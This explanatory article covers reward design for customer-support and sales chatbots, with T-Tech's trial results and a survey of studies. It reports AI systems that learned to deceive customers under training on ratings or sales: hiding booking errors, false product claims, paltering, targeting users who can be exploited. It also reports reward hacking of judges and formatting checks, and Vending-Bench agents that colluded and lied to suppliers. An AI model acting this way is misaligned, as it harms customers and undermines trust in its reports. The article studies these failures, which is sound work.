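The researchers compared versions on 500 other conversations that staff had taken over after the bank's old rule-based bot failed to handle them. Each conversation stops at the customer's last message, the agent produces a single outcome, and GPT-5.5 judges it. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that make an unsupported statement, distort the evidence or break a rule. Intent match is the share of outcomes, of any type, that address what the customer needs. The answer rate is the share of conversations in which the agent answers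 in text, and it shows when an agent avoids mistakes by answering less.

### What staff knew and the agent didn't

Human staff can see records that the agent can't, which is a problem for the obvious approach of training the agent to imitate their recorded replies. Walker, a checking agent built on GPT-5.2, split 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each claim in the agent's own sources. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question.

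About half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Others relied on rules that weren't in the agent's knowledge base (its collection of reference documents). In one reply, an employee told a customer that an application's status updates within 96 hours. Walker couldn't find this rule, and an editor added it.

The unsupported share is probably less than a quarter. On 100 test examples, Walker found 90% of the real gaps, but about a third of its flags were false alarms. If those rates hold for the whole set, the true share is closer to 19%.

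An agent trained to imitate staff replies with the unsupported claims deleted matched the customer's intent in only 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained to imitate GPT-5.5. A deleted claim may have been what the customer needed. The researchers therefore stopped training the agent to imitate staff replies and instead used the verified claims in those replies as a list of points that a good answer should cover.

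### Supported answers or complete ones

The reward starts from two scores between 0 and 1. Precision, $p$, measures how well the evidence the agent looked up in this conversation supports its claims. Coverage, $c$, measures the share of verified staff claims that the answer includes. The last column of the table combines the hallucination and answer rates into the share of all test conversations that got an unflagged answer.

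| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answer rate | Unflagged answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% | 23% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% | 58% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 19% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean and retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% | 51% |
| The same, with rulebook gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% | 66% |
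| Style in place of coverage | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 60% |
| Precision-led core, with rulebook gate | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% | 69% |
| Precision-led core, with weighted rubrics | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% | 82% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 81% |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5, for comparison | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 52% |

When the reward was precision alone, the agent earned nothing extra for including claims it might get wrong, and it could score well with a short reply that left part of the question unanswered. A reply with no factual claims would be perfectly precise, so the researchers capped its precision at 0.6. Hallucinations fell sharply from the untrained model's level, but so did intent match.

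Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a different shortcut when they rewarded a Meta model for precision alone. The trained model gave more correct facts, but some had little to do with the question, and a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time. After they added a small reward for beating the untrained model's answer, that figure rose to 54.4%, and precision barely fell.

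T-Tech's coverage-only version had the opposite fault. The agent earned points for every verified staff claim it included and lost none for anything it added, so it hallucinated even more than the untrained model. When the target was all staff claims, including those Walker couldn't verify, the hallucination rate reached 82.4%. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in medical questions. A judge preferred their coverage-trained model's answers to the starting model's only 10.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% when they also rewarded precision.

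Both teams combined the two scores with a harmonic mean. T-Tech used the version that weights them equally:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pc}{p + c}$$

With the harmonic mean, a high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on the other. If precision is 0.9 and coverage is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. T-Tech's results with the harmonic mean fell between those with each measure alone. Intent match recovered to 68.3%, but a third of the answers still contained something the judge flagged.

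### A bonus for looking things up

The agent trained on the harmonic mean had almost stopped searching the knowledge base. It answered from patterns memorised in training, which are often right but give it no evidence for the case at hand. The researchers added a bonus of $0.2\,p\,q$, where $q$ is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent found, and capped the total at 1. Multiplying by the precision $p$ reduces the bonus when the agent finds the right document but misstates it.

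The bonus cut hallucinations from 32.5% to 26.7%, but the agent also answered less often. The share of conversations with an unflagged answer fell from 55% to 51%.

Doubling the bonus to $0.4\,p\,q$ raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%. The researchers suspect that the cap on the total reward caused the increase. For example, an answer with a precision of 0.8, a coverage of 0.6 and full retrieval has a harmonic mean of 0.69, and the smaller bonus adds 0.16 for a total of 0.85. Removing every unsupported claim raises precision to 1 and the total to 0.95. With the larger bonus, the original answer already reaches the cap of 1, so removing its unsupported claims adds no reward. When all eight attempts reach the cap, their rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. This explanation is plausible but untested. The difference of four points could also be due to chance, since each test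 had only a few hundred text answers.

A retrieval bonus could also teach an agent to search when it doesn't need to. This risk is limited because half of the training conversations required no search of the knowledge base, and searching in those earns no bonus. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) report this problem in an earlier T-Tech model, which learned to call a tool whenever it was in doubt because it was rewarded for exactly correct tool calls. They kept the reward and added training examples in which no tool was relevant. Another of their models learned to satisfy formatting rules with almost empty replies. They stopped this by penalising replies that a second model scored as poor.

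### Forbidden facts and familiar style

A supported statement can still break a rule. For example, the agent's tools may show the inviter's bonus, but the agent mustn't reveal it to the invited friend. The researchers had a judge give each answer a score, $g$, for compliance with the rulebook, and multiplied the whole reward by $0.4 + 0.6g$, a factor they call a gate. Hallucinations fell from 26.7% to 17.2%, and the answer rate rose by almost ten points. The test counts broken rules as hallucinations, so penalising them in training was bound to help on this measure. Intent match stayed low, at 59.1%.

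To make the agent more helpful, the researchers tried to get it to write like staff. They sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and gave each scenario a template with the expected steps, level of detail and tone. The templates used placeholders for amounts and dates so that a judge could score style without checking facts. The new reward replaced coverage in the harmonic mean with a blend of 70% style and 30% intent.

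Intent match rose by 13 points to 72.4%, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 23.5%. The same judge scored intent in training and in the test, so part of the gain in intent match may come from the agent learning to give answers that this judge scores highly, rather than from better intent matching.

### A larger incentive for precision

The researchers then replaced the harmonic mean with $p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$, because low coverage removes most of the incentive to be accurate in a harmonic mean. If an answer covers only a fifth of the verified claims, raising its precision from 0.8 to 1 adds just 0.01 to the harmonic mean, but 0.09 to the new core. An accurate answer that includes none of the employee's points also earns up to 0.3 instead of zero, which is fairer when the agent chose different but equally valid points.

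This change alone reduced hallucinations from 17.2% to 12.3%, while intent match and the answer rate each moved by less than two points.

Quality assessors then read 674 of the agent's answers and wrote down the problems they found, such as confusing the inviter with the friend, leaving out when a bonus would arrive, or ignoring a customer's frustration. The researchers turned recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's conversations and flagged the agent significantly more often than experienced employees.

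Each check has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, with the highest weights for forbidden disclosures and breaches of mandatory rules. The researchers replaced the rulebook score with these checks and a measure of how badly the answer misses the customer's intent. Hallucinations dropped to 8.1%, intent match rose by 10 points, and the answer rate rose by 11. The researchers added the checks and the intent measure together, so the results don't show which caused the improvement. The rise in intent match is also less surprising because the new reward includes intent.

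The final version adds penalties for malformed output and for generating more than 5,000 tokens on one case. These penalties changed each offline measure by at most one point, but long outputs cost money and keep customers waiting.

Better search would apparently not remove the remaining errors. When the researchers gave the final agent the correct passages for 207 questions that needed the knowledge base, its hallucination rate fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. The judge found facts from outside the evidence in 0.8% of the agent's answers and distorted evidence in 8.0%. In an example the researchers constructed, an agent reads that a status updates within 96 hours and writes that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

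### One reward under the final formula

The complete reward for an answer is

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c_{\text{eff}}) + 0.2\,p\,q\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\; w_{\text{traj}}$$

Here $c_{\text{eff}}$ is coverage, limited by how well the answer meets the customer's intent. If the intent miss, $s$, is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, coverage counts for at most 0.4, however many staff claims the answer repeats. The factor $w_{\text{rule}}$ is $0.4 + 0.6(1 - v)$, where $v$ is the sum of the failed checks' weights and $0.15s$, capped at 1. The factor $w_{\text{traj}}$ is 1 unless the output is too long or malformed.

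Suppose a customer asks where her bonus is, and the agent finds every relevant section but doesn't mention when the bonus will arrive. In this invented example, the answer has a precision of 0.9, a coverage of 0.7 and an intent miss of 0.2, and that omission has a weight of 0.3.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective coverage | the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Core | 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) | 0.711 |
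| Retrieval bonus | 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.180 |
| Violations, $v$ | 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Rule factor | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 | 0.802 |
| Reward | (0.711 + 0.180) × 0.802 | 0.71 |

Including the date, with the other scores unchanged, would raise the answer's reward from 0.71 to 0.87. If the agent had still omitted the date and had generated 6,000 tokens over several steps, a further factor of (5,000/6,000)² would reduce the reward from 0.71 to 0.50.

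The rule factor penalises violations, but an answer that breaks a rule can still outscore one that breaks none. An otherwise perfect answer that reveals the inviter's bonus to the friend fails a check with a weight of 0.5 and still earns 0.7. A fully accurate answer that breaks no rule but covers only 40% of the points earns 0.58 if the case needs no search. If these were the best two attempts in a group, training would favour the one that reveals the bonus.

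### The proxy that picked the wrong agent

Before the live trial, GPT-5.5 compared the style version's answers with the final version's, using the template for each scenario as a guide, and preferred the style version in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But in the nine-day trial, the style version closed only 78.6% of conversations without staff, against 84.4% for the final version, and reduced the time staff spent per customer by 11.0%, against 28.6%.

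The researchers had compared this judge's choices with those of three human annotators on 1,500 pairs of answers. The judge agreed reasonably well with the majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). This showed that the judge could recognise the answers people preferred, but the check didn't measure whether customers who received such answers would need staff less often.

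The trial doesn't prove that imitating staff lowered containment, because the two agents also differed in the core of the reward and in the ten checks. A fairer comparison would be with the rulebook-gate version, which differs from the style version only in using coverage, but the trial didn't include it.

The company's three trained agents ranked in the same order on offline hallucination rate and live containment, with the final version best, the imitation-trained agent second and the style version last. Intent match and answer rate each gave a different order. But GPT-5.5, which the company also tested as an agent, had a higher hallucination rate than the imitation-trained agent and the highest containment, 85.2%. Four agents are too few to establish which offline measure a company should trust.

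Offline scores can work well elsewhere. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared successive versions of a card-delivery agent at the bank Nubank. Versions with fewer failures in offline checks also got better ratings from customers and solved more problems without staff. The checks covered specific mistakes, such as failing to look up delivery data. These may affect whether a customer gets help more than tone or structure does. The versions also differed far more than T-Tech's, since the first could only search documents and transfer customers. Nubank improved the agent's prompts and tools but didn't train it on these scores, so there was less pressure to exploit the checks' weaknesses. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) argues that a company has to measure the link between an offline score and live results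 rather than assume it.

### How reliable the judges were

GPT-5.5 supplied the training scores and also judged the offline test, so the agent's test results could have improved because it learned patterns in GPT-5.5's scoring. The researchers therefore had three other models judge the final version and the imitation-trained agent.

| Hallucination rate according to | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
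|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 8.6% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Imitation-trained agent | 13.6% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

All four judges flagged fewer hallucinations in the final version's answers, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge. However, the absolute rates vary by judge. A company that wanted fewer than 5% of answers flagged would reject the final version with GPT-5.5 as the judge and accept it with Kimi K3.

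Agreement with people was weaker. On 1,025 held-out answers, 83% of the hallucination judge's flags matched a flag from at least one human reviewer, and the judge caught 74% of the answers that reviewers flagged. Kappa was only 0.378. Some of the disagreement came from the reviewers' software, which garbled currency symbols and made correct answers look wrong. After the researchers corrected for this and for omissions that the reviewers had missed, kappa rose to 0.619. They made these corrections after seeing the disagreements, so the higher figure may be somewhat too high. The judge also missed 103 real errors.

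### The trial against the old bot

The company then tested the final agent against the old bot for eight days, with about 17,600 conversations for each.

| Measure | Old bot | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| At least one error, according to experts | 25.9% | 9.3% |

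Containment rose by 17.5 points (95% interval 16.4 to 18.8), and staff spent 30.4% less time per customer. Fewer customers contacted support again, so the agent probably didn't achieve this by driving them away. But the gap in repeat contact shrinks from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so some customers may have just taken longer to return rather than been better served. The drop in ratings could be due to chance, and only about one in ten customers left a rating.

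In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, experts found critical errors in 0.7%, well below the company's limit of 5%. The paper doesn't give the old bot's critical error rate. The overall error rate is better evidence of improvement. It was 9.3% for the new bot and 25.9% for the old one, and most of the difference came from actions unrelated to what the customer needed. After the launch, experts found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, though the mix of customers may have changed.

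The new agent in the trial had a revised knowledge base, a more flexible design and different tools as well as a trained model, so the 17.5 points don't measure the effect of the reward alone. The candidate trial measures that effect better, because all its new agents could use the same sources. The final version beat the imitation-trained agent by only 2.2 points of containment in that trial, but made fewer critical errors (0.9% against 3.1%). Both trials covered a single subject at one company, where the agent could look things up but not pay a bonus or change a record.

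The final agent also matched customers' intent less often than the imitation-trained one, both in the offline test (71.5% versus 80.4%) and on 500 later conversations (69.3% versus 77.2%). Part of this gap may come from counting a suitable transfer or exit as a match even though the agent hasn't answered, since the imitation-trained agent exited in 22.9% of cases.

The reward may also have discouraged some transfers that customers needed. A transfer earns points only if the customer's last message contains words that ask for a human, or if the case needs no search of the knowledge base and none of the eight attempts looks up the customer's records. Under its instructions, the agent should transfer a customer who keeps disputing a refused bonus but never asks for a person. If any attempt checks her application, however, that transfer earns nothing.

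## When rewards teach an agent to mislead customers

T-Tech's reward depended on whether the agent's own records supported its claims. A reward based on sales or customer ratings doesn't include that check. If a false claim makes a sale more likely and nobody compares it with the facts, training makes the claim more common, even when the chatbot is instructed to be honest.

Suppose the phone company's chatbot writes two pitches for each customer, and training teaches it to imitate whichever pitch the customer prefers. At first, 2% of the pitches contain a false claim, perhaps because the model has confused two plans. When a pitch with a false claim competes with one without, customers prefer the false one 60% of the time. If $q$ is the share of all pitches with a false claim, the share among the winning pitches is

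$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q) \times 0.6$$

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches contain a false claim, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. If the model reproduces the mix of pitches it learned from, even a slight advantage for false claims increases their share. In this invented example, the share rises from 2% to 2.4% after one round of training and to about 11% after ten.

Work on negotiating agents had already shown that rewards strongly affect an agent's tactics. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reports that agents bargaining in ordinary language did much better when trained to achieve their own goals than when trained to imitate people. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) used 6,682 dialogues about items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. A bot that learned strategy and wording together agreed too easily, so the researchers had the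 learning method choose only broad moves, while a separate component retrieved suitable wording. With this division, the reward can lead the bot to make tougher counter-offers but can't lead it to make up false sentences of its own.

### Pitches that compete for buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested training almost identical to that in the phone company's example. They told two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write one-paragraph pitches for 1,024 electronic products from Amazon and to stay true to the product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two pitches for each product, chose one and explained why. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. The other also taught it to predict the customers' explanations.

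The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product, and its judgments matched a human's on 18 of 20 pitches.

| Model and what it learned from | Wins against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
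| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the Llama model. The version that won 56.3% of its contests misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before training. The 14.0% rise came from the version that also learned from comments. The 6.3% is the first version's lead over an even split among customers who had to buy one of two products, not an increase in sales in the usual sense.

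The 14.0% increase rests on small counts, about 27 pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. The paper's error margins come from running the judge three times, so they leave out chance variation in the pitches the model wrote. That variation can be considerable. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, income and similar facts, and untrained Qwen then scored 1.17% instead of 0.91%. The choice of customers can't affect a model that hasn't trained on them, yet the relative gap between these two scores is twice the 14.0% increase.

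The consistency of the increase in misrepresentation is more convincing than its size. Misrepresentation rose in all eight sales comparisons, across two models, two methods and two sets of customers, but the highest rate was only 3.58%, up from 2.44%. The comparisons share starting models, so they aren't eight independent confirmations. Qwen's results also fit the proposed explanation poorly, because in the main experiment it misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more.

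In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and the version that also learned from comments described "soft and flexible silicone". The case may well be made of silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim, because the product description doesn't mention it.

El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of pitches to people and kept the answers of 38 who passed attention checks. These participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted which pitches people like. However, at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would contain a misrepresentation, so the test can't show whether people are persuaded by false claims.

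The models had the same instruction to stay true to the description before and after training, so that instruction is a weak safeguard once training rewards something else. Model providers may not intervene either. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's job on election speeches but accepted the one on sales pitches.

### A booking assistant that hides its errors

Ratings can also reward deception when customers can't see what the chatbot did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated an assistant that booked flights, hotels, restaurants and events. In every conversation, the booking system returned an error that the customer didn't see. A second model played the customer and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training taught the assistant to imitate the best-rated sixteenth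 of conversations and avoid imitating the worst-rated sixteenth, and the next round began with the updated model.

The assistant was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. Customers tended to give poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and within a few rounds the assistant learned to hide the error. It might claim that the booking had succeeded, ask for further details as if it hadn't tried yet, or discourage the customer from booking, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

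The researchers acknowledge that real booking systems fail much less often. With fewer errors, training would reward the lie less often, but the lie would still get the better rating whenever an error occurred.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which it found harmful behaviour from the training data. The model could see the booking system's error messages and was told that hiding an error from the user was deception. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim to have made bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The researchers tried four versions of the filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. None was clearly best across their tasks.

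Invented ratings for three replies to a failed hotel booking show why the filter had this effect.

| Reply | Rating at the end of the chat | Rating after the travel date |
|---|---|---|
| "Your room is booked." | 9 | 1 |
| "Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" | 6 | 6 |
| "The booking failed. Please try again later." | 3 | 5 |

Without a filter, training favours the false confirmation. If the filter removes it, the highest-scoring reply left is the question about the weather, which contains no false statement. Delaying the reward until after the travel date also eliminates the false confirmation, because by then the customer has arrived at the hotel and found no room booked. But a customer who stayed at home never learns that the booking failed, so the evasive question about the weather can still score higher than the honest reply.

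When the booking system returns an error, the software could display it automatically, as with the notice that customers are talking to a machine, so that training can't favour hiding the error. Williams and colleagues didn't test this remedy, and it works only for facts that the software records.

The researchers tested another common safeguard, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In a separate experiment with a therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful habits, this made little difference even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

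The therapy experiment also shows that an agent can learn to mislead selectively. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and treat the others properly. In a variant where half of the users rewarded it, the only visible difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, and the model learned to use that to tell them apart. A sales chatbot might similarly learn which customers are unlikely to check a bill. This extrapolates from simulated therapy to sales, but in both settings the reward depends on how a particular person reacts.

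The behaviour also spread beyond the task in which it was rewarded. A model trained to give advice on risky activities, such as gambling, consistently lied about bookings. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour isn't limited to one small model.

### Ratings before and after the customer knows the result

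A customer who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat is rating the outcome she expects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on these ratings with training on ratings given after the outcome of the purchase is known.

In the simulated shop, a customer chooses among three products and needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot is given a table of each product's features, while the customer has to ask about them. Sometimes the table doesn't specify the feature. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, plays the customer, decides what to buy and picks the better of two services. In the hindsight version, it is told whether the product it bought has the feature before it picks the better service.

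The researchers also calculate how well the customer really did. She scores −1 if she buys a product without the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scores 1. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate different averages of this utility:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

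Here $s$ is a possible state of affairs, such as the television having 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is the customer's utility in $s$. The customer's belief in $s$ after the chat is $b(s)$, and $P(s)$ is the probability of $s$ used to simulate the outcome. The chatbot can change $b$ by making a claim, but it can't change $P$ as long as the simulation ignores what the chatbot wrote.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does and the customer is 90% sure this is true. Her expected utility is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot admits that none is suitable, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the honest answer if she rates the chatbot immediately. If she rates it after delivery, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

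The researchers tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 people. Each person received a shopping task, asked one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. Everyone gave one rating before buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and another afterward. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
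|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. People's satisfaction at that point had no detectable relationship with how well they had done when they used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but satisfaction and outcomes were correlated for the other chatbot.

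This is the strongest evidence for any remedy here, because real people tested the results. But the test was simple. It used ten shopping tasks with prepared answers, and participants weren't choosing products for themselves. It also left out the untrained model, so it can't show whether training on immediate ratings made the chatbot worse for people. In the simulations, however, customers' utility fell steadily during such training and ended below zero.

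Hindsight ratings have two further weaknesses. People who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable product would keep its good rating. Because the ratings depend on results, they can also reward a chatbot for presenting a guess as a fact. Suppose the table doesn't specify a television's resolution, and 60% of similar televisions have 8K. If the chatbot claims that this one does and the customer buys it, her average utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it admits that it doesn't know and she leaves, her utility is 0.

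Simulated hindsight avoids waiting weeks to see the outcome, but it requires knowing what the outcome would have been. A shop can look up a television's resolution, but the phone company would have to predict whether a customer will use enough data to need the unlimited plan. An inaccurate forecast could teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong plan. The chatbot would still gain nothing by misleading the customer about how much data she needs, because the forecast doesn't use what the chatbot says.

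### What training changes in the answers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what chatbots from the *RLHS* experiments told customers after training on immediate ratings. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. A language model then classified the chatbots' answers.

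| What the product data show | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so the data supported about 73% of the chatbot's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. The chatbot became more accurate about products that had the feature, so testing only those products would be misleading.

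The researchers then asked whether training had confused the model or had made it less willing to report what it could work out. They put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and used the probability of its answer as a measure of belief, $p$. With $y$ equal to 1 if the chatbot claimed the feature and 0 if it denied it, their "Bullshit Index" is

$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs, or consistently contradict them, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. A probability from a multiple-choice question is only an indirect sign of what a model "believes", but the result suggests that better product data alone wouldn't have made the answers honest.

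### Honesty checks and misleading truths

Adding an honesty term to the reward is the obvious fix, and it helped with ByteDance's OlaMind and T-Tech's agent. But neither experiment also rewarded sales, so the results don't show how large the term must be when a false claim earns money.

Checking whether each statement is true also misses answers that mislead without containing a falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* calls this paltering. In one example, an answer mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. In the shopping scenarios, the rate of paltering rose by 57.8% and that of unverified claims by 55.6% after training on immediate ratings.

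Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, also became more harmful to customers. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, a paltering answer was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 after. The drop for unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. A company that penalised only unverified claims would therefore do nothing about paltering, which was the more harmful of the two after training.

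Penalising paltering directly is difficult because people disagree about what counts as misleading. In Liang and colleagues' studies with 1,500 participants, agreement between individuals was barely better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed.

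The phone company could instead list the facts a customer needs before she buys, such as the price after a discount ends and the cheapest plan that covers her usage. It is easier for code to check whether she received these facts than for a judge to decide whether a pitch gave the wrong impression. This resembles the coverage term in T-Tech's reward, except that the list would be based on what customers need to know rather than on what staff wrote.

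### A profit target in the prompt

Some widely reported examples of AI dishonesty in business involve no training on sales. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The model is given its profit target only in the prompt, so its behaviour is at most indirect evidence about training rewards.

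In a simulation reported in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

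The broken agreements are a poor measure of harm to customers, because a seller that secretly undercuts a fixed price saves them money. The lies to suppliers are more worrying, because they show that a current model may deceive a business partner when it has a profit target. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that an earlier Claude model directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. But a model might treat a competitor or a supplier differently from a customer who asks for help.

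A profit target has also coincided with an agent being too generous to real customers. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its prompt, which includes "Your task is to generate profits". The agent gave discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items. Anthropic later added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. These customers may not be typical, since they worked for an AI company and could haggle with the shop over Slack, but the result shows that an agent may only loosely follow a target in its prompt.

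A prompt can also make a chatbot's advice less honest. *Machine Bullshit* tested models that had to serve both a user and an institution whose interests conflicted. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and by 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. A company can test for this effect cheaply by running the same conversations with and without the commercial target.

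### Simulated buyers and real markets

Simulated customers may be easier to fool than people. Those in *Moloch's Bargain*, who include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, know nothing about the products beyond the pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers could draw on other knowledge and penalise invented claims.

The 200 people in the *RLHS* test weren't much better protected, though. Their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings was 3.74 until they learned what they had bought. They could ask only the chatbot about the feature they needed, so they couldn't have found out the truth just by being sceptical. In an ordinary online shop, customers could compare the chatbot's claim with the specifications on the page. They are most at risk of being misled about facts they can't look up, such as whether a refund has gone through.

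Simulated buyers may also become more realistic if customers send AI assistants to shop for them, because a chatbot will then have to persuade another language model. El and Zou point out that training against simulated buyers would then closely match the chatbot's actual work, including any weaknesses the simulated buyers have.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task, so a company can't apply a rate from any of these experiments to its own chatbot. Training for likes lowered the rate of made-up figures in Llama's social media posts from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%, while Qwen's rate nearly tripled under one method. In *Machine Bullshit*, the large increases in misleading language came from the shopping scenarios the chatbot had trained on. Across 2,400 scenarios for 100 other kinds of assistant, each type of misleading language rose by only about 8% to 10%.

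Field results give some reason for optimism. Neither Tannenbaum's trial nor the experiment by Fang and colleagues found that a sales chatbot led to more returns. However, these studies didn't isolate the effect of training a chatbot on a reward for sales.

A dishonest seller may also lose customers, which gives the company a stronger reason to stop when more people find out. In an invented example, a false claim raises the phone company's sales from 20% to 35% of chats, and each sale brings in 60 euros of profit. The claim then adds 9 euros of profit per chat. If a buyer who discovers the lie leaves and takes 150 euros of other profit with her, the claim stops being profitable once about 17% of buyers discover it and leave. Many customers would notice a wrong monthly price on their first bill, but far fewer would ever learn that a cheaper plan would have suited them.

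Even when a lie costs the company money, the loss affects training only if someone adds it to the reward, as the company did when it subtracted points for returns after the exaggerated pitch.

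## Testing a reward before and after launch

A company can find many faults in a reward before training a chatbot with it. A reward is a formula, so the company can use it to score any conversation, including ones that employees write as tests.

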